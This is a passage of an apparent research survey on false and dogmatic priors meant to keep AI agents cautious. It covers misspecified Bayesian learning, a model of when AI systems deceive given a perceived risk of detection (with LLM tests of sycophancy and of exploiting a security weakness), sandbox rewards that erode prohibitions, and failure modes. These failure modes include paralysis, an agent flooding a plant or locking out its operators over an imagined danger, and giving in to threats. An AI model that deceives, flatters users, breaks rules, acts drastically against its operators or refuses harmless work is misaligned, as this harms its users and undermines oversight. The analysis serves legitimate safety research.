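Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a "dogmatic prior", which makes an agent stick to whatever policy the prior's designer chose. They meant it as a warning that the theoretical agent AIXI can behave very badly if someone chooses its universal prior carelessly or maliciously.

The construction starts with any universal prior, ξ, and any policy, π, that a computer can run. It adds an environment, ν, that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The dogmatic prior is

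ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. These weights add up to less than 1, which universal priors allow. After rescaling, ν has a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + ε) and ξ has the rest. If ε is 0.1, the weights are about 0.91 and 0.09.

While the agent follows π, both components give the same probability to everything it sees, so their weights never change. If it departs from π, it expects zero reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its overall expected reward is at most 0.09. The agent therefore stays with π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.09.

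Leike and Hutter's Theorem 7 generalizes this. For any computable policy π, universal prior ξ and ε above zero, there is a universal prior ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and π's expected average future reward under ξ is above ε. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the agent discounts the future enough for its total value to be finite.

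In the earlier example, an agent with this prior would refuse a novel action that gives a reward of 1 and stay with a familiar one that gives 0.8. The dogmatic agent refuses because it assigns a large probability to an ordinary reward of zero, unlike the Golden Handcuffs agent, which is deterred by a small probability of an enormous loss.

The dogmatic prior still gives the true environment some weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the theorem to a prior over a list of separate environments. It gives each environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and sends the agent to hell otherwise, then moves most of the original's weight to the twin. The true environment keeps at least ε times its original weight, but the agent never deviates from π, so it never sees evidence that would distinguish the true environment from its twin.

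As Leike and Hutter note, such an agent still learns to forecast the rewards from its own policy, but this doesn't help it find a better one. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. The dogmatic agent stays with π and earns a third of the possible reward, although random guessing would earn half. When choosing repeatedly among slot machines, the agent can get stuck on any machine with a positive expected payout.

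The agent's caution is therefore only as good as π. With a small enough ε, the agent's total discounted reward comes as close as the designer likes to what π would earn, in every environment. A designer who already had a safe, computable policy might as well run it directly. The dogmatic prior adds only the freedom to abandon π when the agent expects very little reward from following it and so has little to lose. This could happen when the agent expects its operators to switch it off, a situation in which a designer would hardly want it to depart from π.

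The caution created by the dogmatic prior also ends if a mentor departs from π once and a positive reward follows. Such a reward is impossible under ν, so ν drops to zero weight and the agent goes back to ξ. This assumes that the agent's history doesn't distinguish the mentor's actions from its own, as in Ebtekar and Cohen's construction.

Leike and Hutter mention some exceptions. The threat of hell doesn't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and such an agent still succeeds at predicting sequences. Dogmatic priors also fail if the agent looks further and further ahead over time and every environment on its list is a Markov decision process in which it can always get back to any state, which rules out a hell.

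Other agents explore deliberately. One of them, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, eventually earns close to the best possible reward on average, whichever universal prior it starts with. To do so, it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. Exploration that reliably corrects a harmful belief in the prior would also correct one meant to keep the agent cautious.

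### Leaving the truth off the list

A prior that excludes the truth can keep an agent cautious even while it watches safe demonstrations because, as described earlier, a learner whose hypotheses are all wrong comes to believe whichever is closest to the truth. Berk (1966) showed this in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, along with the fact that beliefs need not settle when several hypotheses are equally close. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to very large sets of hypotheses and found conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

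Suppose an agent thinks that a novel action causes a loss either 10% or 20% of the time, when in truth it never does. A safe demonstration has a probability of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of 10% by 1.125. After 100 demonstrations, those odds have grown by a factor of about 130,000. In general, t observations multiply the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 by roughly

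e^(t × (K₂ − K₁))

where K₁ and K₂ are the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two hypotheses from the truth. Here they are 0.105 and 0.223.

The agent becomes almost certain that the loss rate is 10%, and its estimate never falls below that. With a penalty of 99, it refuses the action whenever it puts the probability of a loss above 0.002, so it would still refuse after a million safe demonstrations. This is structural pessimism, in which the agent has no hypothesis optimistic enough to justify the action. An agent that also gave a prior weight of 0.8 to "no loss" needed only 24 safe demonstrations before it stopped refusing.

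The designer has to exclude every hypothesis that would let the agent stop being cautious, not only the true one. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that losses occur 10% of the time but stop after the hundredth trial. Until then, it makes the same predictions as a constant 10% loss rate. After that, every safe demonstration favours it, and if it started with a reasonable weight, the agent soon stops being cautious. The agent that could not believe in Kennedy's assassination escaped its false belief in much the same way, and an agent with a rich set of hypotheses has many ways to do so.

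### When behaviour and belief support each other

An agent's choices usually affect what evidence it sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the theory of misspecified learning to this case. An agent is in Berk-Nash equilibrium if its behaviour is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs give weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the evidence its behaviour produces. For a single agent that receives no private signals, they measure the misfit of a hypothesis θ by

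K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × KL(x, θ)

where the sum runs over the available actions, σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, and KL(x, θ) is the divergence of θ's predictions about x from the truth. An action that the agent never takes drops out of the sum, so the agent may believe anything about it that its hypotheses allow.

Esponda and Pouzo show that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium. An agent may also keep switching between actions while the share of time it spends on each one settles. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that those shares also form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent considers only immediate payoffs and its best-fitting hypotheses agree about the actions it takes.

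An agent's predictions can be wrong in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) contrasts this with self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent's beliefs must match what it observes after every action it takes. The dogmatic agent meets this stricter condition once it has learned what π earns. An agent that expects losses 10% of the time and never sees one fails the condition, but it has no better hypothesis to switch to.

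A prior that excludes the truth can also make an agent return to a bad action indefinitely. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. At a price of 2, average sales are 34 and revenue is 68. At a price of 10, average sales are 2 and revenue is 20. The seller correctly assumes that average sales equal a − b × price, but considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and values of b from 3 to 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4.

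A seller who always charged 2 would find that a = 40 and b = 3 fit perfectly. Those values predict sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller would switch to that price. But a seller who always charged 10 would see how poor sales are at that price and switch back. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 about one time in 36. At that rate, the best-fitting hypothesis predicts the same revenue from both prices, so the seller never learns that the higher price is a mistake. A designer who excludes the truth to discourage one action could therefore lead the agent to keep returning to another.

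### Limiting how safe an agent can think deception is

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to AI systems that might deceive people. In their model, an honest action always gives a value of V_H. Deception gives V_S if it succeeds and V_F if someone detects it, where V_S is greater than V_H and V_H is greater than V_F. If the agent thinks the probability of detection is θ, it expects deception to be worth

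(1 − θ) × V_S + θ × V_F

This equals V_H when θ is

(V_S − V_H) ÷ (V_S − V_F)

which Xu and colleagues call the critical risk. The agent prefers deception if its estimate is below the critical risk and honesty if it is above.

Suppose V_S is 10, V_H is 5 and V_F is −20, which makes the critical risk 5/30, or one in six, and that the true risk of detection is 0.5. Deception is then worth −5 on average. The agent's long-run behavior depends on the range of risks it can consider. If it keeps deceiving people, its estimate moves to the value in that range closest to 0.5, but if it is always honest, it learns nothing about the risk.

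An overconfident agent might consider only risks of being caught from 0 to 0.1. However often people catch it, its estimate never rises above 0.1, and at that risk deception still seems to be worth 7. So it keeps deceiving people and loses an average of 5 each time.

A pessimistic agent might consider only risks from 0.3 to 0.9. Even at 0.3, deception seems to be worth just 1, so the agent is always honest.

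A conflicted agent might consider estimates of deception's risk from 0.1 to 0.6. If it deceives people often enough, it learns the true risk and stops. But if it has always been honest, it has no evidence that rules out the 0.1 estimate, which would justify deception. Honesty is therefore a Berk-Nash equilibrium and deception is not, but Xu and colleagues still count deception as "rationalizable", which roughly means that some belief the evidence permits would justify it. They call this state brittle alignment.

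This seems too pessimistic about a Bayesian agent that remembers everything. Each deception adds evidence about the risk, so an agent that kept deceiving people would eventually become sure that the true risk is 0.5 and stop, though it may do harm before then.

Xu and colleagues state in Proposition 7.3 that the system is safe, meaning that no unsafe action is rationalizable, if and only if the lowest risk the agent can consider is above the critical risk. They also point out that the pessimistic agent stays honest even if the true risk is low. If the true risk were 0.05, deception would actually be worth 8.5, but the agent would never find out.

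The proposition holds only for fixed payoffs, since the critical risk depends on them. If the value of successful deception rises from 10 to 16, the critical risk rises to about 0.306. The agent that can't consider a risk below 0.3 now has a hypothesis under which deception is worth 5.2, slightly more than honesty. For any minimum risk below 1, a large enough payoff makes deception worth more than honesty under some hypothesis the agent can consider. So limiting what the agent can believe prevents reassuring evidence from leading it to deceive, but a larger payoff still can. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid this problem by capping real rewards at 1.

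### What the experiments tested

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They ran more than 30,000 trials of 50 rounds each, for over 1.5 million interactions. In each round, the model received up to ten of its latest choices and their results before choosing again.

The first experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the theory, the agent wrongly assumes that the approval rates for agreeing with and correcting the user add to 100%. Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 70% of corrections. An agent that always agrees infers that users would approve of 40% of corrections, so it keeps agreeing. One that always corrects infers that they would approve of 30% of agreements, so it keeps correcting. Honest correction is the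 only stable behaviour if users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreements.

The models talked to users with false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat, under 100 combinations of the two approval rates. They were reliably honest only where the theory predicted. Where both rates were high, different runs ended in different behaviour, and where both were low, the models kept switching. This fits the theory, but a model following a much simpler rule, repeating what just worked and dropping what just failed, would also switch a lot when both actions usually fail.

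In the second experiment, the models chose between reporting a security weakness for a reward of 10 and exploiting it. An exploit earned 100 if it succeeded and −100 if the security system caught it, so the critical risk was 0.45. Xu and colleagues varied the true risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran each combination of model, risk level and agent type ten times. They measured how often the model chose the exploit in the last 40% of rounds.

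Models with the overconfident prompt chose the exploit almost every time, even when the security system was nearly certain to catch them. Models with the pessimistic prompt almost never chose it, even when there was no risk. Models with the conflicted prompt chose it less often as the risk rose, but many still chose it when the risk was above 0.45.

The prompts make these results hard to interpret. The overconfident prompt put the risk below 10% and added "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", which is an instruction to ignore evidence. The pessimistic prompt put the risk above 90% and added "Safety is your highest priority", which gives the model a goal as well as a belief. A model that simply followed these instructions would produce both results, whatever its own hypotheses about the risk.

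The pessimistic models also got almost no evidence against their supposed belief, since they hardly ever tried the exploit. A better test would give them a record of someone else's successful exploits and omit the instruction about safety. The conflicted models had access to only their last ten rounds, so after ten honest choices in a row, they had no record of any penalty. This could explain why they returned to the exploit at high risk levels, even without Berk-Nash theory.

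The experiments show that a short description of an attitude to risk can outweigh plain feedback over 50 rounds, but they provide little evidence about whether a prior in the theory's sense would do so. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, other methods closer to the theory, such as a separate risk-assessment module that cannot output a probability below a fixed minimum, training data with more examples of failure and caution, or disabling the parts of a network that represent low risk.

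### Very strong priors and prohibitions

Most economic research on misspecified learning takes the agent's mistake as given. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines when such learners would survive competition with others, judged by their actual payoffs. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) also models selection, and treats a prohibition as the limit of an increasingly strong prior.

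In one model, an agent repeatedly faces a situation where it must break a rule to complete its task or obey the rule and leave the task undone. People reward one of the two choices each time. The agent estimates how often they reward breaking the rule, and breaks it with that probability. If its estimate is 20%, it breaks the rule 20% of the time.

Brennan and colleagues explain this policy, which looks odd for a single agent, by imagining many copies that all receive the same verdict. Only the copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. If every copy always made the more popular choice, a single verdict for the other choice would eliminate them all. The population grows fastest in the long run if the share of copies making each choice matches how often people reward that choice.

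The agent starts with a Beta(α, β) prior. After n verdicts, k of which rewarded breaking the rule, its estimate is

(α + k) ÷ (α + β + n)

α and β work like counts of imaginary earlier observations. With α = 1 and β = 10,000, the agent starts roughly as if it had seen people reward obedience 10,000 times.

If people never reward breaking the rule, k stays at 0, and the agent's probability of breaking it keeps falling but never reaches zero. Proposition 7 gives limits on the expected number of violations over J verdicts, which is at least

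α × ln(1 + J ÷ (α + β))

and at most α ÷ (α + β) more. With α = β = 1, the agent breaks the rule about 4.5 times in 139 verdicts. With β = 10,000, the expected number falls to 0.014, and it doesn't reach 1 until after about 17,000 verdicts. The number grows without limit for any finite β, however, because the logarithm does. Only an infinite β, which amounts to a prohibition, prevents violations forever.

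A designer could instead give probability q to the exact hypothesis that people never reward breaking the rule, and spread the rest over a Beta prior. The expected number of violations then stays below −ln q, however long the agent runs. If q is 0.99, the limit is about 0.01. This is essentially Hutter's limit on total fear, with q in place of the truth weight w_μ.

But a single reward for breaking the rule removes this protection, because such a reward is impossible under the exact hypothesis. Suppose q is 0.99, the rest of the prior is Beta(1, 1), and people have rewarded obedience 100 times in a row. The agent now breaks the rule with a probability of about one in a million. If people then reward it once for breaking the rule, that probability rises to 2/103, or about 2%.

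That reward might come from a "sandbox", a training environment where an automatic scorer rewards completed tasks and ignores the rules, so its rewards are misleading evidence about what people want. Brennan and colleagues calculate how many of these rewards, after 100 rewards for obedience, would make the agent break the rule at least half the time. They also consider the case where the designer is mistaken and people do reward breaking the rule 5% of the time. The table shows both cases, with α = 1.

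| Prior | Expected violations in 139 verdicts, if people never reward them | Sandbox rewards needed to reverse the agent | Chance that 100 copies survive 139 verdicts, if people reward violations 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.52 | 100 | 0.92 |
| β = 100 | 0.87 | 199 | 0.31 |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 10,099 | 0.001 |
| Prohibition | 0 | never | 0.001 |
| q = 0.99 on "never", the rest on Beta(1, 1) | 0.010 | 100 | 0.04 |

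For the Beta priors, any change that makes the agent harder to corrupt also makes it less likely to survive the designer's mistake. The prior with q = 0.99 prevents most violations while the evidence is consistent, but it gives no extra protection against the sandbox and leaves the agent little chance of surviving a mistake.

The results in the last column are so severe partly because copies that make the unrewarded choice leave no descendants. Brennan and colleagues show that if copies that refuse a rewarded task can still leave some descendants, strict obedience can be the best policy even when people occasionally reward breaking the rule. An agent can then always obey while its estimate is below some threshold and change its behaviour only if the evidence raises the estimate above it. The agents in the earlier sections that maximise expected reward work in a similar way, so occasional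 violations continue indefinitely because of the matching policy as well as the prior.

A strong prior also lasts only if later training preserves it. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks on human-style rewards, with about 139 examples of each situation, and then moved them to a sandbox. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rules 12% of the time after 21 sandbox examples of each situation. Networks that learned to predict the verdicts by training on only the newest example broke the rules more than 97% of the time after three or four examples of each situation.

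### Misleading evidence and correct evidence

Xu and colleagues present it as an advantage that their pessimistic agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the true risk. This protects the agent from someone who fakes a record of safe results. But Bayes' rule uses only the record's probability under each hypothesis, so a prior that makes the agent ignore a fake record also makes it ignore a genuine one with the same contents.

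Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far the designer trusts the evidence the agent will receive. Suppose a designer is 90% sure that an action is harmful, and that taking it would be worth −20 if it is harmful and 2 if it isn't. If the action is harmless, a long record of good results will eventually appear. If it is harmful, such a record will appear only if someone tampers with the evidence, which has a probability f. An agent that acts on the record does better than one with permanent caution by an average of

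0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × f × 20 = 0.2 − 18f

This is positive only if f is below 1/90, so permanent caution is the better choice here if the designer thinks the chance of tampering is more than about 1%. If the designer were only 50% sure that the action was harmful, the chance of tampering would have to be above 10% for permanent caution to be better.

Brennan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They recommend prohibitions for specific situations in which the right conduct is well established and a violation would be very harmful. They recommend learning where people's judgments are uncertain or may change. A designer who can replace the agent's prior can also lift a prohibition that no evidence can change. But the designer would have to notice without the agent's help that the prohibition was a mistake, since the agent would neither try the forbidden action nor learn from anyone who did.

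## When does a false prior make an agent useless or less safe?

If a false prior makes an agent permanently cautious about a harmless action, the only loss is the reward that the agent misses. But a false prior can also stop an agent from doing anything useful, or lead it to take drastic action against a danger that doesn't exist. Researchers have proved or measured some of these failures, mainly those that lower an agent's reward or distort what it learns. The evidence for failures that would make an agent more dangerous consists of arguments and worked examples.

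### When every action looks dangerous

Suppose an agent gives a 2% chance to a loss of 99 whatever it does. If there is no loss, its familiar action pays 0.8 and a novel one pays 1. The expected rewards are

familiar action: 0.98 × 0.8 − 0.02 × 99 = −1.196

novel action: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1

A false prior that makes every action seem equally dangerous doesn't make an agent that maximises expected reward any more cautious. If a novel action looked better without the prior, it still looks better with it, so the agent still takes it.

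Under the Golden Handcuffs rule, a mentor takes over because the best available value is −1. This happens at every step until the agent's fear fades, so the mentor chooses every action until then. Without a mentor, an agent programmed to stop whenever its prospects looked this bad would do nothing.

If the prior includes the truth, the paralysis must end, but the limit Ebtekar and Cohen prove on mentor calls can be very high. It is proportional to ln(1 ÷ w_μ). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives this quantity as K(μ) × ln 2 under the universal prior, or about 0.69 for each bit in the shortest program for the true environment. For a world that takes a million bits to describe, about the size of a small image file, the limit is 6.9 billion calls when L is 99 and γ is 0.99. At one decision a second, that many calls would take about 217 years.

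If the prior excludes the truth, the agent's caution may never end. Suppose a loss carries a penalty of 99 and any other outcome earns a reward of 1. An agent whose prior rules out loss rates below 10% for every action will never expect its best action to be worth more than −9.

An unlimited penalty would be worse still. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) proves that if an agent gives some weight to every computable environment and its possible losses have no limit, the expected utility of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined. The agent then has no way to choose between policies.

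The proof compares how fast probabilities shrink with how fast losses can grow. The prior gives the jth program at least some computable minimum probability. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints before halting. B(j) exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc constructs environments that match everything the agent has seen so far and then inflict losses as large as B(j). For infinitely many of them, the probability multiplied by the loss is at least 1, so the expected-loss sum does not converge. More evidence doesn't help, because such environments can be constructed to match any evidence.

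The simplest remedy is to bound the loss. De Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), shows that a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The Golden Handcuffs agent meets this condition because L is finite.

Infinite values can also paralyse an agent that has no false beliefs. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Infinite Ethics* that if the universe already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, moral theories that add up value seem to imply that it never matters what anyone does. An agent following such a theory is indifferent between its options, whereas de Blanc's agent cannot evaluate them.

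### Drastic protection against an imaginary danger

A designer can avoid paralysis by making sure that some actions still look safe, but a lot depends on which ones. Imagine an agent in charge of a chemical plant that cannot catch fire. Leaving the plant alone always pays 1. The agent's prior, however, gives a 1% chance to a fire that would cost it 99, so it values leaving the plant alone at

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0

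The agent could also flood the building. It believes this would rule out a fire, and its reward signal takes little account of water damage, so it values flooding at 0.7 and therefore floods the building. With accurate beliefs, it would have left the building alone.

Acting on the false belief also keeps the agent from correcting it. If the agent had waited, each day without a fire would have been evidence against the danger. Once it has flooded the building, the absence of a fire is no longer evidence, because the flooding would have prevented one anyway.

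To state the general condition, let u be the reward from an action if no loss occurs, and let q be the probability of loss that the agent gives to that action. The expected reward is

u − q × (u + L)

The false prior therefore pushes the agent towards the passive action only if

q(drastic) × (u(drastic) + L) > q(passive) × (u(passive) + L)

When L is large, this roughly means that the false loss must be more likely after drastic actions than after passive ones. In the plant, leaving things alone has a real advantage of 0.3, so the agent will leave them alone if it believes flooding has more than about a 0.7% chance of leading to the imagined loss.

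A larger penalty makes the problem worse. If L is 9,999, the agent floods the building even if this only reduces the imagined risk from 1% to 0.99%. If the agent also believes that its operators could cause the loss, it might lock them out to prevent it.

The mentor doesn't step in when the Golden Handcuffs agent plans to flood the plant, because flooding looks like a good plan and keeps the agent's value at 0.7. But the agent still has some protection, because by Theorem 5 it never takes an action that would create a sufficiently novel moment. If nobody has ever flooded the plant and L is large enough, flooding also carries a large imagined loss. This protection weakens once mentors have flooded the plant in a few safety drills.

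A dogmatic prior built around doing nothing meets the condition by design because, under that prior, losses occur only after the agent acts. This helps only where doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for an agent driving a car round a bend.

### Giving in to threats

People could also exploit a cautious agent by threatening it with a large loss. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands money and threatens to kill so many people that paying has the higher expected value, even though the threat is almost certainly empty. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that the problem doesn't depend on infinite quantities, unlike Pascal's argument for believing in God, known as Pascal's wager.

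Yudkowsky worried that simplicity priors make agents vulnerable to such threats. These priors assign lower probability to longer programs, regardless of how long they run or how much memory they need. A short program can therefore describe an enormous number of victims, and the stakes can grow much faster than their probability shrinks.

Bostrom turned the story into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which the mugger promises a reward instead of making a threat. Pascal's utility has no upper limit in the dialogue, and he is not averse to risk. A later variation, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, drops the mugger's magical powers and relies on the tiny chance that an everyday act, such as buying a stranger a pint, affects humanity's long-term future.

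*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) applies the argument to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Another agent claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale. The AI would give up a small amount of resources even if it thought the threat had only a 10⁻¹² chance of being credible.

A finite L limits this weakness but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent earns 0.8, and someone uses a threat to demand a favour that would reduce this to 0.7. If the worst outcome the agent can imagine is a reward of 0, it gives in only if it thinks refusal has more than a 12.5% chance of leading to that outcome. If it can imagine a permanent reward of −99, a chance of about 0.1% is enough, and if L is a billion, one in ten billion is enough. The person making the threat doesn't need any power to carry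 it out, because the agent's prior already allows a loss that nobody could inflict.

These figures assume that paying removes the danger. An agent with a universal prior also considers hypotheses in which paying causes the loss, and if these are as probable as the ones in which refusing causes it, the two cancel out. A threat works only if hearing it makes the agent consider the loss more probable after refusing than after paying, which might well happen if the agent has learned that people sometimes carry out their threats.

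The first such threat may also be novel enough for a mentor to take over. If L is large enough, the agent won't pay until a mentor has, so its resistance depends on that of its mentors. People could also waste the mentors' time by repeatedly staging strange events, but only a limited number of moments can be novel enough to trigger a call. With the earlier values of c = 1/4 and L = 999, there can be at most 125 such moments.

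*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reviews several general remedies, including capping utility, as the Golden Handcuffs agent does. One objection in the essay is that an immortal agent might one day reach its cap and have no reason to do anything more. Setting the cap is also difficult. For a cautious agent, a lower L weakens blackmailers' threats but also reduces the designer's protection against novelty.

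The economist Robin Hanson suggested another remedy, which is to assume that a random person is unlikely to have power over a vast number of people. If the probability falls in proportion as the stakes rise, a bigger threat is no more persuasive than a small one. The essay points out that this reasoning would also make people absurdly doubtful that they could do anything about global warming, which will affect billions or trillions of future people. It would also prevent a designer from making the agent more cautious by increasing L, because the probability of the imagined loss would fall in proportion and the expected loss would stay the same.

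An agent could instead treat very small probabilities as zero. But someone who ignores any chance of 1 in 20 or less would agree to roll a 20-sided die, winning a penny on 1 to 19 and losing everything on a 20. Such a rule would also remove the agent's caution, because an agent that ignored chances below 1% would ignore the 0.3% danger that made it refuse the novel action in the earlier example.

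These last two remedies fail because the designer relies on the same response to small chances of enormous losses that the blackmailer exploits. The designer might do better with a restricted set of hypotheses in which only the agent's own unfamiliar actions lead to the imagined loss and nothing another person says or does can trigger it.

### Errors in ordinary predictions

A hypothesis that predicts a disaster also predicts ordinary events, and evidence about those events can change its weight. Suppose an agent has a safe hypothesis, under which a sensor unrelated to any disaster reads "high" half the time, and a disaster hypothesis, under which the sensor reads "high" 60% of the time. The agent initially considers the safe hypothesis 1,000 times more likely. The world is in fact safe, but the sensor reads "high" 60% of the time. After 500 readings, 300 of them high, the odds have shifted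 by a factor of about 24,000 toward the disaster hypothesis, and the agent is 96% sure of it.

The designer can prevent this by giving each disaster hypothesis a harmless twin that makes the same ordinary predictions. Sensor readings then cannot change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. The universal prior already includes such twins because, for any program that simulates an environment, it contains versions with and without an added disaster.

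A prior that contains many false hypotheses and omits the true one can cause a less obvious problem. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested this with artificial data. The learner had to predict one quantity from up to 50 others, only four of which mattered. It assumed that random errors had the same typical size for every data point. In fact, about half of the data points had no error and every quantity exactly zero, and the rest had larger errors to compensate.

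The learner's best hypothesis used the right four quantities and predicted as well as possible on average, but Bayes' rule favoured hypotheses that used too many quantities and fitted noise. Over roughly the first 100 data points, the learner's squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The learner eventually recovered, but took longer when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the number of candidate quantities to 100. When the assumption about errors was correct, the extra candidates did essentially no harm.

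Suppose, for example, that a learner thinks a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, when it is really 0.6. The better hypothesis is 0.8, but after 50 tosses, 0.2 fits the results at least as well about one time in ten. If the probability really were 0.8, this would almost never happen. When a learner has a long list of hypotheses and all of them are wrong, there is a good chance that a bad one will fit best at any given moment.

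Bayes' rule also gives more weight to hypotheses that assign the data a higher probability. A blend of several bad hypotheses can assign the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis does, even though the blend's average predictions are poor. This can happen only if the set of hypotheses excludes the truth and is nonconvex, meaning that some blends of its members are not in the set. Berk's result, that beliefs settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth, therefore needs stronger conditions than it might seem when the set of hypotheses is large.

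Ebtekar and Cohen avoid this problem by assuming that the prior includes the truth. A practical system's prior probably wouldn't, so a designer who added many imaginary disasters might also make the system's ordinary predictions worse. This is an extrapolation, since Grünwald and van Ommen studied regression, not agents. They showed the effect in experiments but didn't prove it for regression, though Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

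Their remedy is to weaken the evidence by raising each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × likelihood^η

If η is 1, this is ordinary Bayes' rule, and if it is 0, the agent never learns. The SafeBayes method chooses η by checking how well individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict each new data point. In one experiment it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted much better than ordinary Bayesian inference.

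A lower learning rate also makes deliberate false beliefs last longer. An agent that gave a weight of 0.2 to a 10% loss rate needed 24 safe demonstrations before it would take the novel action. With a learning rate (η) of 0.4, it would need 60.

### Lost reward

Any weight that a designer gives to false hypotheses leaves less for the truth, which slows learning. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, measured the cost as regret, the total expected reward that an agent misses by not always taking the best action. They considered two actions and two hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of w, the worst-case regret over T steps grows in proportion to

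√(T ÷ w) when w is small, and √((1 − w) × T) when w is close to 1

The proven upper and lower bounds match up to constant factors, so with a poor prior, giving the truth a hundred times less weight makes the worst-case regret ten times larger.

Their worst case for a poor prior involves two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 half the time under both hypotheses. The second actually gives that reward slightly more than half the time, but the false hypothesis predicts slightly less than half. Only the second action provides evidence about which hypothesis is right, and an agent that mostly believes the false one rarely takes that action.

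The upper bounds assume that no single reward can change the odds between the hypotheses by more than a fixed factor. An impossible loss violates this assumption because it has a positive probability under one hypothesis and zero probability under the other. Liu and Li's results show how much a low prior weight on the truth can hurt performance, but they therefore don't bound the harm from adding an impossible loss.

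The bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, 2H² × B × TV, still holds when the prior includes impossible losses, because B depends only on the range of real rewards. If a Thompson sampler gives a weight of 0.003 to an imaginary danger and real rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most 0.6 over ten steps, out of a possible 10. But the bound grows with the square of the number of steps, so in this example it exceeds the total possible reward after about 167 steps and is no longer informative. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that the bound can't be much lower in general, because some priors lead to a loss of about a quarter of it.

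A cautious agent gets no such assurance, because the bound applies to agents that base each decision on n random draws from the posterior, and it grows in proportion to n. An agent that averaged 1,000 draws would usually notice a danger with a weight of 0.003, but the limit on its losses over ten steps would rise from 0.6 to 600. Simchowitz and colleagues mention the extreme case of an agent that always takes a particular action if its prior gives any weight to that action being best. A tiny change in the prior can completely change what such an agent does. A designer who wants a small false belief to cause a firm refusal needs the same sensitivity.

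In *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013) found that the harm from a bad prior also depends on how much an agent explores. Their algorithm, which explored less than its rivals, did better when the prior was not seriously misleading but less well when the prior was badly wrong.

An agent whose prior is wrong by accident can learn a better one from earlier tasks. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, with six actions and ten steps per task, agents that did this soon outperformed a Thompson sampler with a fixed, wrong prior. But the same method would also remove false beliefs that a designer had added on purpose.

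### When the impossible happens

An outcome that is impossible while the equipment works may become possible when it fails. For example, if the Golden Handcuffs agent uses squeezed rewards and its reward sensor comes loose and reads 0, the agent receives the equivalent of −99.

A single sensor fault can make an agent refuse an action it had learned to accept. Suppose an agent gives half its weight to the hypothesis that a novel action never causes a loss and spreads the rest over all loss rates, using the Beta(1, 24) distribution from the earlier table. After 500 safe trials, it puts the chance of a loss on the next trial at about 1 in 12,000. If a faulty sensor then reports one loss, the hypothesis that losses never occur drops to zero weight, and the estimated chance rises to 1 in 263. With a penalty of 99, the agent starts refusing the action again. It would need 475 more safe demonstrations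 to accept the action, compared with 74 at the start.

The fault also removes Ebtekar and Cohen's limits on mentor calls and on lost reward, which both assume that real rewards are never negative. Both limits rely on Lemma 2, whose proof compares the agent's prior with an edited one that rules out the loss. If the loss occurs, the edited prior gave zero probability to what happened, and the comparison is no longer valid. Theorem 5 makes no assumption about real rewards, so the agent still avoids sufficiently novel actions when acting for itself.

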